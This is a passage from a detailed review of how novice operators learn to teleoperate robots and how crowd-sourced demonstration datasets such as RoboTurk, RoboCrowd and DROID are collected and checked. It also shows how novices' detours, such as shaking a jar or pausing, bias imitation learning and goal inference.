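| Novices, ordinary hand | 47.7% | 56.3% |
| Novices, all markers colored | 54.0% | 53.7% |
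| Novices, thumb and index colored | 46.3% | 57.3% |
| Experts, ordinary hand | 62.0% | 70.0% |

The thumb-and-index recordings were the worst of the novice sets for the point-cloud policy and the best for the marker policy, though they beat recordings made with the ordinary hand by only one point. Switching from the point-cloud policy to the marker policy improved their results in all five repetitions. Their lead over the ordinary-hand recordings was 14 points at ten seconds and had vanished by 30 seconds, so the marker policy mostly gained speed from them.

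Yamaguchi and colleagues connect the reversal to operators steering by cues the policy can't observe. Actions that consistently follow those cues can look inconsistent when matched with the policy's observations. With markers, for example, an operator can see parts of the mug that the full hand hides from the depth camera. This can't be the whole explanation, because the people who saw all 11 markers in color had the same clear view, and their recordings trained the best point-cloud policy of the three novice groups.

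Selection may also play a part. The researchers drew the 100 demonstrations from each group's pooled successes, so operators who succeeded more often contributed more. In the ordinary-hand group, where operators differed most, the most skilled probably supplied a disproportionate share. With the easier picture, weaker operators contributed more, which would lower the average quality of that pool even if the picture improved every individual's recordings.

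Each policy was trained on 100 demonstrations, so these results leave out the most practical benefit of the thumb-and-index picture, which is 38% more usable recordings from the same number of attempts. A laboratory would normally train on all the usable recordings, but Yamaguchi and colleagues did so only for a preliminary check on a physical robot, with five extra real demonstrations for fine-tuning. In that check, the point-cloud policies succeeded in five to seven of ten trials, which is too few trials to rank them. The marker policy used an idealized object detector in simulation, so its advantage over the point-cloud policy would probably shrink in a real workshop.

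### The camera view

*Interface matters* (Luo, Chacon Quesada et al., 2025) compared first-person and third-person camera views for lacing a shoe with two robot arms, a task that involves soft material and small holes. Demonstration time and consistency differed significantly between the views. The comparison used expert demonstrations, so novices may respond differently, and a laboratory that can offer both views should time a few attempts with each.

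When a team can choose what the operator sees, there is a case for showing the view that the policy will have. An operator who can see the far side of a mug through a camera that the policy lacks may reach for the handle when nothing in the policy's input shows where it is. Yamaguchi and colleagues placed the display camera and the policy's depth camera in the same pose.

### What longer practice achieves

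Ten minutes and 20 successes are not enough practice for everyone. The best evidence on longer practice comes from a study of hand guidance at the University of Waterloo. On five different days, 28 students who had never taught a robot came in to guide the arm of a Pepper humanoid through four cleaning tasks. Nobody told them how to move the arm, and the experimenter stayed out of the room.

The operators cleaned an average of 78.5% of the surface in the first session and 89.7% in the third, with little change after that (91.2% in the fifth). They also got faster and rated the work as less effortful. Each session had four demonstrations, so most of the improvement came within the first twelve.

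Individual results varied widely around the average. On the two harder tasks, clearing paper clips and similar objects from a table, nine students did well from the start. Fifteen began poorly and improved, mostly over the first three sessions. The other four never became good at these tasks, and the highest average any of them reached in a session was 67.5%. These four used both hands about a third as much as the others and hardly ever held the robot's upper arm. A trainer could tell people to do both, but nobody has tested whether that instruction would have helped them.

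In another experiment, 27 people of mixed experience recorded demonstrations in two sessions. Twelve gave consistently good demonstrations from the start, while the rest did so only in the second session. The first session is therefore a poor basis for judging an operator.

People may improve more slowly with VR controllers and spacemice than these curves suggest, because Li and colleagues found that those interfaces take more practice. The Waterloo study also simulated the robot's learning by having it play one of three prepared movements at the end of each session, so the curves show improvement in the area cleaned, not in a learned policy.

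### What to show and tell operators

Instruction can replace some of this trial and error. In the 2025 doctoral thesis *Democratizing robot learning*, Sakr tested three ways to train novices to guide a robot by hand. The novices either practised and reviewed their own attempts, watched an expert, or held the gripper while the robot replayed an expert's movement. All three methods improved their demonstrations, and the improvement carried over to new tasks. When people taught an arm to press buttons set in holes, watching an expert reduced teaching time the most. Freeman had earlier piloted the same methods in *Train to Train*, but with nine novices, too few to tell which worked best.

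Video also did better than text when novices taught a robot to fold a towel, in part because people tended not to read the whole manual. Vanc and colleagues noticed that successful demonstrators seemed to plan the complete task before they moved the robot. Recordings with long hesitations, repeated turning of the gripper or a missing last step were less likely to replay successfully. A training video could easily advise operators to decide on the whole movement first and not to stop before the object is down, although Vanc and colleagues observed the habit and did not teach it.

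Novices also need to know how to divide a long task. In *Investigating the Impact of Experience*, Moorman, Gopalan and colleagues had 28 people guide an arm by hand to teach it reusable parts of a task, such as picking up one box of medicine. After a practice round, participants worked through four kinds of task in about three hours, watching a video of an expert's solution after each one. In each new kind of task they divided the work better, took less time and recorded fewer redundant pieces. Everyone both practised and watched the videos, so the design can't separate the effect of practice from that of the videos. Participants carried over knowledge of what to demonstrate, which is different from skill with the arm.

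Sakr, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Can Everyday Users Efficiently Teach Robots by Demonstrations?*, trained people in where to demonstrate. Their 24 novices used a joystick to steer an arm through a maze on a whiteboard, and the robot had to learn to reach the end from anywhere in a starting zone. After each demonstration, software retrained the robot and tested it from 56 starting points. For each region it combined the distance by which the robot missed the goal, the collisions, and the points outside the workspace into a weighted sum $p$, and used this to calculate the entropy

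$$H = -\sum p \log p,$$

a measure of how uncertain the robot still was there. A headset then showed the operator either a map of this uncertainty or just the most uncertain spot.

After three guided trials, people taught without guidance, first on the same maze and then on a reversed version. Sakr and colleagues measured their efficiency as

$$\eta = \frac{\epsilon}{|D|},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the share of test points from which the robot succeeded and $|D|$ is the number of demonstrations. Someone who covers 90% of the zone with nine demonstrations scores 0.10, and someone who does it with three scores 0.30. Efficiency on the new maze improved by up to 198%, which is close to that threefold difference.

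The figure is a maximum for the new maze, and it comes from a learner that generalizes from very few examples. An image-based policy that needs 100 demonstrations would leave much less room to reduce the number of demonstrations. The method also can't distinguish a region with no demonstrations from one with bad demonstrations. If the operator scrapes the maze wall, the region stays uncertain and the headset directs her back there without showing what went wrong. *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills* (2021) likewise reports that guided novices chose more informative examples, but those novices picked two points with on-screen sliders and never handled a robot.

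### Feedback after each attempt

*Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives operators feedback on what went wrong. Operators controlled a Unitree G1 humanoid through a headset that tracked their hands. The software scored each attempt from 0 to 10 based on four signs of trouble: commands close to the robot's limits, jerky motion, a gripper that opened and closed too often, and time spent standing still. The thresholds for these signs came from expert recordings of the same task.

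In parallel, a vision-language model (a model that interprets images and text together) looked at camera frames every 2.5 seconds and judged which step of the task the robot was on and how far along it was. With $L$ steps, the overall progress is

$$p_t = \frac{100}{L}\left((i_t - 1) + \frac{c_t}{100}\right),$$

where $i_t$ is the current step and $c_t$ is the percentage of it that is complete. Halfway through the third of four steps, $p_t$ is 62.5. A sustained drop means that the operator is redoing something. A language model then turned the evidence into advice on what failed, when, and what to change.

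Narayanan and colleagues first compared the system with expert review on 100 recordings, 28 of which were failures. The system flagged 24 of the failures and wrongly flagged two successes. Recognizing failure is easier than the system's main purpose, which is to find poor technique in successful attempts, such as a handover with both arms stretched almost to their limits. For this harder task, they report only in general terms that the system and the expert mostly agreed about causes. The system took 43 seconds to give feedback after a typical 50-second attempt, or about 20 if the analysis began during the attempt, while an expert needed 15.

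Three novices took part in the pilot. All three tried the handover task, with results averaged over 30 attempts.

| | Feedback on this task | Success | Quality score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator 1 | No | 67% | 8.2 | 45 s |
| Operator 2 | No | 53% | 5.6 | 72 s |
| Operator 3 | Yes | 87% | 9.4 | 51 s |

The operator with feedback did best on success and quality, but with only one person's results, we can't tell whether the feedback or that person's ability was responsible. Operator 1 was faster without it. The system that gave the feedback also produced the quality score, so an operator could learn to score well without making recordings that were better for training. Narayanan and colleagues trained no policies and describe the pilot as preliminary. A laboratory with an experienced operator available could have that person watch new operators and comment, at least until someone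 runs a proper comparison.

Coaching can make it harder to infer operators' goals from their demonstrations. The system told some operators to grasp the object at its far edge, which leaves room for the receiving arm. If they comply, a learner without access to that advice may infer that they care about where the robot holds the object. Teams that want to infer goals should store the instructions and feedback with the recordings, and instruct operators more on how to handle the device than on which path to take.

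### Letting the robot do the awkward part

Some movements stay hard however well people train. An operator may never be able to hold the gripper perfectly level while moving it, or turn her wrist through three full revolutions. *Hybrid Imitation Learning* (van Haastregt, Orthmann and colleagues, December 2025, revised 2026) describes a system that lets operators hand such movements to the robot by pressing a button, choosing from a menu or speaking a command. The four kinds of command lock the gripper's orientation, move the arm to a preset viewpoint, save the current pose for later use, and run a fixed routine such as unscrewing a cap.

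The recording includes the command itself. If $x_t$ is the ordinary action, the policy learns to predict

$$a_t = [x_t, p_t],$$

where $p_t$ has one entry per command, +1 when the operator triggers it and −1 otherwise. When the trained policy predicts a trigger, the robot runs the same routine and then returns control to the policy.

To make the comparison fair, Van Haastregt and colleagues inserted the commands into existing simulated demonstrations. In one task, the robot threads a square nut onto a peg and sees only through a wrist camera. Moving to a viewpoint above the peg raised the policy's success rate from 37.2% to 53.1%. In another task, putting a mug in a drawer, the success rate rose from 20.3% to 32.3%.

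Cleaner motion alone did not produce these gains. When the researchers trained on the modified nut demonstrations but left out the trigger, success dropped to 29.7%, below the rate with the original demonstrations. The policy then had to imitate the move to the viewpoint from camera images that gave little indication of where to go. On a real robot, a policy that could trigger the unscrewing routine removed the cap in 14 of 21 trials, while one without the trigger removed it in 8. The policy without the trigger often lifted too early because a cap after one turn looks almost the same as a closed one.

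None of this measures how the commands affect novices. The simulated operators never used them, and Van Haastregt and colleagues did not measure workload. A beginner would plausibly benefit most from a locked orientation, but would also have more commands to learn. The trigger log solves the problem, described in the previous section, that automatic alignment creates for goal inference. A learning algorithm can use the log to identify motion that came from a routine and exclude it when estimating what the operator wanted.

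### Training a new operator, step by step

No experiment has tested a complete training program, so the steps below combine results from different devices and involve some judgment.

The operator should first do the task with her own hands and watch a short video of a good demonstration on the actual device. The trainer tells her to plan the whole movement, finish the last step and, if several starting positions matter, spread her attempts across them. The trainer also gives her advice about the device, such as holding the arm with both hands.

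The new operator then practises with the same picture, camera and time limit as in the real recordings. Ten minutes is a reasonable minimum. A success rate is a better test than a count of successes, because someone who needs 80 attempts to succeed 20 times can still pass a count. A laboratory might, for example, require at least 16 successes in a fresh block of 20 attempts. An operator who succeeds half the time would pass less than 1% of the time, and one who matches the experts' 90% success rate would pass about 96% of the time. Harder tasks will need a lower threshold.

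An operator who hasn't passed after 45 minutes should stop for the day and return on another. In the Waterloo study, most of the improvement had happened by the third session, so it's sensible to end training after three sessions without progress. Before dropping an operator, it's worth changing what she sees, automating the hardest movement or trying a different device. Dropping people also removes what they would have shown about how they want the task done. This matters more for goal inference than for training a policy that only has to get the mug into the box.

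Practice attempts should stay out of the first training set, as should any attempt in which the equipment moved the robot without a command. Yamaguchi and colleagues restarted attempts in which lost hand tracking had thrown the arm off course, and did not count the failed ones. But none of these studies compared policies trained with and without an operator's early recordings, so the laboratory should store those recordings in case they prove useful, labelled with the session, the attempt number and any feedback the operator had received.

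## Collecting demonstrations from many people

A laboratory can give a few operators several practice sessions and drop those who don't improve. It has much less control over someone who connects from home for two hours, or who tries a robot on the way to lunch. Such people can supply many recordings quickly, but they make most of them while still learning the controls.

### Driving a robot with a phone

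*RoboTurk* (Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) was an early platform for collecting demonstrations over the internet. Remote workers controlled a simulated arm by moving an iPhone while watching the arm in a web browser on a second device. The phone tracked its position and orientation, and a server moved the simulated gripper to match. The phone vibrated when the arm touched something. The simulation ran on the server, so workers didn't need a powerful computer.

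Eight students took 90 seconds on average to sort objects into bins with the phone, 79 with a VR controller, 113 with a spacemouse-type device and 151 with a keyboard. The difference between the phone and VR was not statistically significant, but with 40 demonstrations per device the test could easily have missed a real gap of ten seconds.

Remote contractors, many working at the same time on separate simulations, then made 3,224 attempts in 22 hours. About 70% of the attempts succeeded. The paper reports 137.5 hours of successful recordings, although its counts and average times imply about 83.

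Fitting nuts onto pegs took the contractors 112 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 60. Sorting took 147 seconds, with a standard deviation of 53. These figures pool every successful attempt, so the standard deviations include both differences between people and variation among each person's attempts. The students had been faster at sorting by phone, averaging 90 to 114 seconds depending on the test condition. Practice may explain part of this, since each student made 200 demonstrations over the whole study.

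Mandlekar and colleagues found that more recordings led to better policies, but their test depended little on how well people had moved. The learning program started 90% of its practice attempts from a moment in a demonstration, then found its own actions by trial and error. With 1,000 demonstrations, it averaged 641 points out of 1,000 at putting a can in its bin, compared with 385 with 100 demonstrations and zero with none. A clumsy recording can be as useful as a smooth one for this kind of learning if it passes through the right situations, whereas behavioural cloning would also copy the clumsiness.

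### Fifty-four people and three real arms

A year later, the platform moved to real robots. Mandlekar, Booher and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Robot Supervision to Hundreds of Hours with RoboTurk*, had 54 people operate three robot arms remotely for a week. The operators searched a cluttered bin for objects, stacked cups and bowls into a tower, and flattened towels and clothes, producing 2,144 demonstrations and 111 hours of data. Everyone was supervised for the first hour, which began with a five-minute tutorial. After that, they could continue unsupervised.

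Completion times varied widely between people, but they fell steadily with experience on the search and laundry tasks. The total movement of the phone stayed about the same while its rotation increased, which suggests that people learned to turn the gripper more skilfully rather than just hurrying. Times did not fall on the tower task because most people used the full five minutes. Anyone could leave after the first hour, so the people who provided the later data may have been those who found the controls easier.

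Behavioural cloning failed on the full set of laundry recordings but partly worked when Mandlekar and colleagues kept only the segments in which the arm moved to a corner of the towel and lifted it. They attribute the failure to the variety of the demonstrations. One person pushed a folded flap open, while another lifted a corner and dragged it, and both ended with a flat towel. The failure is weak evidence about novices' skill, because experts with different methods could cause the same problem. Researchers later used RoboTurk to record datasets graded by operator skill, which allow a better test of skill's effect and are covered in a later section.

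### A robot in a café

In *RoboCrowd*, Mirchandani, Yuan and colleagues (2024) put an ALOHA system in a university café for two weeks, with clear panels around the follower arms and an alarm that warned of collisions. Visitors signed in with a university card, so they were a narrower group than the general public. They followed a tutorial on a tablet, which took less than a minute because people in a pilot had wanted to start at once rather than watch a video or read instructions.

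In total, 231 people recorded 817 episodes, or about 3.5 each. On most days, more than two-thirds of the users were new. Users spent 54.2% of the recorded time on the set tasks, 9.6% on the tutorial and 36.1% on free play, such as trying to unwrap a candy with the grippers.

At most 54% of the time is therefore usable as demonstrations of the set tasks, and a team that wants only good demonstrations would keep less. The researchers graded the task segments by hand from 1 to 3. The top grade required smooth movement and no more than two retries. A segment got the lowest grade if the person retried one step more than four times, dropped a candy on the table, or used the opposite arm from the experts.

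The grades measure similarity to the experts as well as skill. A visitor who uses her left arm when the expert used the right gets a lower grade, even if she did the task well. Taking more than one candy also lowers the grade, but someone who takes three may have wanted three. For goal inference, that recording could be a good demonstration of a goal the researchers didn't set.

### What motivated the visitors

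Two tasks were available each day, and the reward in every task was candy that visitors could keep. On the first day, one task was to take a Hi-Chew from a bin and the other was to take a Tootsie Roll. Visitors spent twice as long on the Hi-Chew task. In a separate survey of 16 people, 81% had preferred Hi-Chews. The tasks were almost equally difficult, so candy preference is a good explanation for the difference in time.

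The evidence that people seek out interesting tasks is weaker. When visitors could take a Hi-Chew from a bin or from a closed plastic bag, they spent 4.2 times as much time on the bag. Mirchandani and colleagues attribute this to intrinsic interest, but opening the bag, taking out a candy and closing the bag again takes much longer than reaching into a bin. If each attempt at the bag took four times as long, an equal number of attempts at each task would produce almost the same ratio.

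The tablet also had a leaderboard. People who looked at it gave more demonstrations, and better ones on average. But the leaderboard may have had no effect, because people chose whether to look at it, and those who kept coming back had more chances to. It also gave visitors a reason to exaggerate, because they marked their own attempts as successes or failures and received points for successes.

Visitors who gave low ratings for how well the robot had done what they wanted also had lower quality grades, but the grades of those who gave high ratings ranged from poor to excellent. People who completed the tutorial smoothly tended to do better afterwards. A collection team could use these ratings and tutorial performance to decide which recordings to check first, but neither is accurate enough to decide which to delete.

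### Adding the café recordings to expert data

Mirchandani and colleagues trained some policies only on expert demonstrations and others on a mixture of expert demonstrations and visitors' task segments of any quality. They trained a third set on the mixture first and then on expert demonstrations alone. The first four rows of the table give success rates over 40 trials. No policy completed either of the last two tasks, so those rows give the average share of steps completed.

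| Task | Expert demonstrations | Experts only | Mixed | Mixed, then experts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Chew from a bin, first day | 30 | 37.5% | 27.5% | 42.5% |
| Tootsie Roll from a bin | 30 | 42.5% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| Hershey's Kiss from a bin | 60 | 20.0% | 32.5% | 35.0% |
| Hi-Chew from a bin, later days | 80 | 20.0% | 12.5% | 40.0% |
| Jelly beans from a dispenser | 100 | 48.9% | 8.9% | 19.7% |
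| Hi-Chew from a closed bag | 100 | 5.4% | 17.1% | 22.1% |

Mixing the visitors' recordings with the expert data made four of the six policies worse. Finishing the training on expert data improved every mixed policy, and four of the six then beat the expert-only policy. The difference between two of these success rates has a standard error of about ten points, so the 20-point gain on the later Hi-Chew task is reasonably convincing, but the five-point gain on the earlier one is not. On the dispenser task, where the visitors' recordings were especially varied, the mixed policy still did far worse than the expert-only one after finishing on expert data.

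The policies learned both kinds of habit from the visitors. Some took several candies at once. Some tried again after a failed grasp, which the expert demonstrations had not taught them to do. The visitors' recordings also helped with a new task, opening a bag of tools. A policy trained on 50 expert demonstrations slid the bag open in 60% of trials, and one trained first on the visitors' candy-bag recordings did so in 80%. The visitors' recordings reduced the need for expert recordings but did not eliminate it, since all the best two-stage policies still required them.

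### Collectors who record more

For *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024), 50 people at 13 institutions used VR controllers and 18 copies of the same robot set-up to record 76,000 successful demonstrations in a year. The demonstrations total 350 hours, an average of seven hours per person.

Collectors worked without constant supervision, following a shared protocol meant to prevent common mistakes, such as aiming a camera where it could not see the robot. At each new location, collectors listed the possible tasks, and software picked one at random for each recording, which kept them from repeating the easy ones. The software also prompted them now and then to change the lighting, move a camera or add an object. After up to 100 recordings, or about 20 minutes of data, they usually moved the robot somewhere else.

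Industrial collections are larger still. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), by the Maniformer team, whose project page is on the robot maker AgiBot's website, draws on about 207,000 hours of recordings. Six operators using flat screens started at roughly 180 to 400 successful items per hour and reached 790 to 1,030 after five to seven weeks. The fastest operator's rate was more than twice the slowest's at the start, but only 30% higher at the end. One possible reason for the improvement, based on the team's logs, is that experienced operators overlap the robot's movements, whereas novices tend to move one part at a time.

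These six people stayed for weeks, so their results don't show how those who quit would have done. Items per hour also measures speed rather than the quality of the path. Still, the figures suggest that output can keep rising long after an operator passes the kind of short practice test described in the previous section.

Long shifts also affect the choice of display. In the Maniformer team's tests, people worked for an average of 62 minutes with a flat screen before feeling discomfort, but only 19 with a VR headset. The headset average excludes two of nine sessions, which ended after three and eight minutes. Including them lowers it to about 16 minutes.

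### How large collections check quality

DROID's collectors judged their own success and marked about 16,000 recordings, or 17% of the total, as unsuccessful. Khazatsky and colleagues released these with a separate label. This self-reported failure rate is not a rejection rate, because a reviewer might have rejected some of the successes for poor technique or accepted some of the failures.

People who later use a dataset can filter it more strictly. *MolmoAct2* (2026) describes a version of DROID that keeps only successful recordings with at least one valid written instruction and removes long pauses. It still contains 74,604 recordings, or about 329 hours at DROID's 15 time steps a second, so the filter removed little. The filter would not remove a detour or a knocked mug as long as the robot kept moving.

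Having a person watch every recording is slow but feasible. *RoboMIND 2.0* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that AgiBot World, another large collection, has a million recordings. Narayanan and colleagues' expert reviewer took 15 seconds per recording. At that rate, one person would need about 4,200 hours, or two years of full-time work, to review all of AgiBot World.

Community datasets have to rely more on software to check recordings. Narayanan and colleagues note that Hugging Face's tool for LeRobot, its open robot-learning library, checks each recording for image clarity, motion artefacts, robot health and idle time. A later section covers automatic filtering in more detail.

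Some faults in demonstrations are hard to find by watching the robot. In a Maniformer experiment, the robot had to pick up a block with whichever hand was nearer, but the block started outside its camera view. In one set of demonstrations, the operator stood in the room, saw the block and reached for it. A policy trained on those recordings chose the correct arm in 50% of 30 trials, no better than chance. Restricting the operator to the robot's view raised this only to 53% when she already knew where the block was. When she had to make the robot lean over and look before choosing, the policy chose correctly every time.

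Each of the original reaches may look competent to a reviewer because the movement itself is fine. The café visitors could have introduced the same fault because they could see the robot and table directly. RoboTurk's remote operators were less likely to do so because they watched a camera stream that also went into the dataset. Deleting clumsy recordings cannot prevent the problem, but a protocol that makes people search for objects can.

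Using many robots adds another source of variation, because two arms in the same pose may give different joint-angle readings if their zero points differ. The Maniformer study simulated this by shifting the recorded angles in a task where two arms passed a test tube between them and inserted it in a rack. A policy trained on unshifted data succeeded at the steps that required precision in 63% of trials. One trained on 25 unshifted and 75 shifted recordings did about as well, at 67%, but replacing those 25 with more shifted recordings cut success to 27%. If each operator always uses the same robot, a shifted zero point can be mistaken for the operator's habit, so each recording's file should identify both the robot and the operator.

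### How turnover determines the share of beginners' data

Suppose person $i$ records for $t_i$ hours and starts recording as soon as they first use the interface. The share of the dataset that comes from people's first hour is

$$\frac{\sum_i \min(t_i, 1)}{\sum_i t_i}.$$

If everyone records for at least an hour, the share of the dataset that comes from people's first hour is the number of people divided by the total hours. In a 100-hour dataset, that share is 5% with five people, 20% with 20 people, and 50% with 50 people.

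By this calculation, up to 49% of RoboTurk's real-robot data could come from operators' first hours. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, since the tutorial and any waiting took up part of the supervised hour. For DROID, the upper limit is about 14%. The average café visitor recorded 3.5 episodes, which would each have to last 17 minutes to fill an hour, so almost all of the café dataset probably comes from first hours.

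| | RoboTurk, real robots | RoboCrowd | DROID |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54 remote participants | 231 café visitors | 50 collectors at research institutions |
| Turnover | One week; free to leave after an hour | Mostly new users on most days | Not reported; collection lasted a year |
| Recorded per person | About 2 hours | About 3.5 episodes | About 7 hours |
| Supervision | First hour supervised, then optional unsupervised work | Remote camera and a help button | Shared protocol and software prompts |
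| Incentive | Taking part in a study; contract work in the 2018 simulation | Candy, interest and a leaderboard | Taking part through a research institution |
| First-hour share | Up to 49% | Nearly all | Up to 14% |

Practising before recording lowers these shares, because the first recorded hour is then no longer the operator's first hour with the interface. The one-hour limit is arbitrary, though. An operator who records 20 hours a week for six weeks contributes less than 1% first-hour data, but the Maniformer figures suggest she may have been improving for most of that time.

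The share of recording time that comes from people's first hours also does not show who recorded the rest. Suppose 45 people record for one hour each and five people record for 11 hours each. First hours then make up half of the 100 hours, as they would if all 50 people had recorded for two hours each, but only five people made the later recordings. A learner that keeps only experienced operators' data would get smoother movements, but it would use those five people's habits to infer what all 50 want.

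## What novices do differently in their demonstrations

People new to a controller stop to find the right button, move the robot along one axis at a time, and nudge the gripper back and forth beside an object. The most detailed evidence comes from 40 people who each taught a robot arm to put a topping on ice cream.

### Forty passers-by and an ice cream

For *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (2024), Yu, Fang and colleagues set up a six-jointed arm in the atrium of a university building and recruited passers-by who were unfamiliar with robots. Each participant used an Xbox gamepad to take one of four topping jars from a shelf, carry it to the ice cream and pour the topping on. They could practise for up to three minutes and had one attempt. The software recorded the arm's joint positions five times a second.

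Thirty-four of the 40 participants succeeded. Of the six who failed, three dropped the jar on the way to the ice cream and two never picked it up properly. But few of the successful attempts were direct. Fourteen participants shook the jar slightly to test whether the gripper held it firmly, and 17 poured out a little first to check that the jar was above the ice cream. One person missed the ice cream because of a poor grip, moved the arm back to its starting position and repeated the whole task successfully.

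Researchers often imitate novices by adding random errors to expert recordings. Yu and colleagues argue that this is a poor substitute, because much of what looks like noise in their novice recordings had a purpose.

### The shaken jar

An operator using a gamepad can't feel whether a jar is slipping from the gripper, so she moves it slightly and watches for slipping. In the recording, the gripper closes and stays closed while it moves a short way to one side and back to roughly where it started, stopping each time it changes direction. It then carries the jar to the ice cream.

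A goal-inference program could conclude from this that she wanted the jar shaken, which is plausible because people do shake jars to loosen what's inside. But a robot that adopted this goal would shake jars it was already holding firmly, and might spill an open one. She actually wanted a secure grip, which a robot with force sensors in its fingers could check without shaking the jar.

The test pour has a similar explanation. The demonstrator tilts the robot's wrist a little and returns it, may shift the gripper by a few centimetres, and then tilts the wrist all the way. A learning algorithm could infer that she likes her topping in two portions, when she was only making sure it would land on the ice cream.

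In both cases the operator moves the robot to find something out. A reward function that scores only the path and its result cannot represent that motive, so a Boltzmann-rational learner can only model the movement as random error or as something the operator prefers.

A behavioural cloning policy that uses only the current image has no record of whether it has already shaken the jar, so it may repeat the shake or skip it.

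### Four kinds of detour

In *Demonstration Sidetracks*, Fang, Yu and colleagues (2025) went back to the same 40 recordings and labelled every stretch that did not lead efficiently to the goal. They rebuilt the scene in simulation so that annotators could replay an attempt slowly, stop it or step backwards. A script found the pauses. Two robotics experts marked the detours and the moments when the task moved to a new stage, and a third checked their labels. The analysis includes only behaviours that appeared in both the original labels and the check.

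The first two columns of the table give their categories. The traces and misreadings are inferences from those definitions.

| Detour | Definition | Trace in the recording | Possible misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Movement in several dimensions, often at the start, that is irrelevant to the task | Position wanders, speed changes often, and the gripper may close on nothing | She wants the arm to visit that area first |
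| Mistake | A run of the same movement that doesn't help or does harm | Steady motion away from the target, often followed by its reverse | She wants the arm to keep its distance from something |
| Alignment | Back-and-forth movement that leaves the robot closer to its target | Short, slow reversals beside an object, usually with no change in the gripper | She wants a slow approach, or one from a particular side |
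| Pause | At least one second without input | Position and gripper stay constant, and speed is zero | She wants the robot to wait there |

Newcomers probably explore to find out what each stick does, and many of their mistakes are probably pushes in the wrong direction. Fang and colleagues attribute alignment to imprecise perception and control. A person who can't judge the distance to the jar makes several small moves where a well-trained program would make one. Fang and colleagues attribute frequent pauses to human reaction time.

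Shaking the jar doesn't fit neatly into these categories. The gripper moves back and forth, as it does in alignment, but gets no closer to a target. Unlike exploration, the movement is relevant to the task. A program sorting movements into these four types could easily mislabel it.

Participants made 14.5 detours each on average (standard deviation 10.5), or about one every six seconds in an average attempt of 84 seconds. Detours took up about 48% of the recorded time, or about 40 seconds per attempt. Twenty-five of the 40 recordings contained at least three of the four types of detour. Most participants still completed the task; Fang and colleagues count 33 successes, one fewer than the original paper.

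These figures come from one task, performed after three minutes of practice. Fang and colleagues didn't label any expert recordings for comparison. Experts also pause and line things up, so inexperience can't account for the whole 48%.

### One direction at a time

Fang and colleagues also report that people controlled only one dimension, such as height or wrist rotation, in 75% of the time steps in which the robot moved. They controlled two dimensions in 12% and three in 10%. The resulting path looks like a staircase, with the robot moving along one axis at a time. A learner could infer that the person prefers right-angled paths or, as with the mug in the first section, wants extra clearance over an obstacle.

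Combining several of the gamepad's controls takes more mental effort than using one at a time, so a practised operator might also move the robot in one direction at a time. The resulting staircase path is therefore better evidence about the device than about the person's skill.

Separating the directions of movement may sometimes be the better technique. In *Understanding Whole-Body Robot Teleoperation Strategies Under Diverse Task Objectives and Constraints*, Lin, Chen and Huang (2026) had 18 people with little robot experience operate a wheeled robot with two arms. The arms followed the movements of handheld VR controllers, and touchpads on the controllers moved the robot's base and raised or lowered its torso. When people poured small blocks from a bottle into a mug, those who relied more on the touchpads when close to the target made fewer errors. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign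 that separating the directions of movement improves accuracy, although more careful people may simply have preferred the touchpads.

### Why more recordings don't average the detours away

Fang and colleagues report that 52% of explorations, 59% of mistakes and 38% of pauses happened within four seconds of a change from one stage of the task to the next. Whether this shows that detours cluster around stage changes depends on the width of the window, which is unclear. They list seven stages, so there are six changes. If the window extends four seconds on each side of a change, the six windows could cover 48 of the 84 seconds in an average attempt, or 57%, and evenly spread detours would give similar figures. If the window is four seconds in total, as another description in the paper suggests, the windows cover at most 29% of the attempt, and detours do cluster around the changes.

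Location gives clearer evidence, as 73% of alignments started and ended within ten centimetres of a target (40% near the jars and 33% near the ice cream cup). This is partly true by definition, since an alignment has to bring the robot closer to something. But grip tests and test pours depend on the task in the same way, because people can only test a grip once they have the jar and their aim once they are ready to pour.

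Detours like these survive averaging. Suppose $n$ people record an action in the same situation $s$. The average is

$$\bar a(s) = a^*(s) + b(s) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(s),$$

where $a^*(s)$ is the action they intend the robot to learn, $b(s)$ is the average effect of detours in that situation, and $\varepsilon_i(s)$ is person $i$'s remaining random error. As $n$ grows, the random errors cancel and $b(s)$ stays. If 30% of people have stopped when the gripper is just above the jar, and the rest move at the intended speed, the average speed there is 70% of the intended one, whether the dataset has 40 people or 4,000.

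Some detours cancel out when demonstrations are averaged, such as equal corrections to the left and right, but the average may be an action that nobody chose. Rahmatizadeh, Abolghasemi and colleagues (2018), in *From Virtual Demonstration to Real-World Manipulation Using LSTM and MDN*, give the example of pushing a box diagonally. A person can push the short side first or the long side first, but the average of the two is a push on the corner, which sends the box somewhere unpredictable. Their simplest network, which had no memory and learned by minimizing squared error, failed all 20 simulated trials of this task. A network with memory that could represent several possible next movements succeeded in 19.

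Goal inference has the same difficulty with the shaken jar. Suppose that shaking takes two seconds, the learner assumes each second costs one unit of reward, and $\beta$ is 1. Someone with no interest in shaking would then do it with probability $1/(1+e^2)$, about 12%. The observed rate is 14 out of 40, or 35%. To explain the difference, the learner can add a bonus $w$ for shaking, so that

$$w - 2 = \ln\frac{14}{26}, \qquad w \approx 1.4.$$

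The standard error of this estimate is about 0.33. With 4,000 people who shake at the same rate, it falls to 0.033, but the bonus remains 1.4, which reflects a preference that nobody has. With that bonus, a robot that can shake a jar in one second would gain 0.4 units by doing it.

The type and number of detours also depend on the circumstances. Lin and colleagues' participants moved their hands more slowly in the pouring task than in three others. When an experimenter chatted with them as they put laundry in a basket, they spent a larger share of the time giving the robot no input. In another task, which had a five-minute limit, they more often controlled different parts of the robot at the same time. The tasks differed in other ways too, so the study can't isolate the effect of each condition. Still, a learner without information about the conversation could wrongly interpret those pauses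 as caution with the laundry.

### Asking people how far they had got

Yu and colleagues mainly wanted to test a kind of feedback that might help with such misreadings. After each attempt, the arm replayed the recording, stopping ten times. At each stop, the participant rated how much of the task was complete, from 0 to 100, and separately scored the robot's performance. The person who started again gave a lower progress rating when the arm returned to its starting position, and this drop marks the earlier work as undone.

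Progress ratings also varied less between people, with an average standard deviation of 11.6 points, compared with 25.5 for the performance scores. Every failed attempt ended with a progress rating below 90, while successful ones averaged 98.8.

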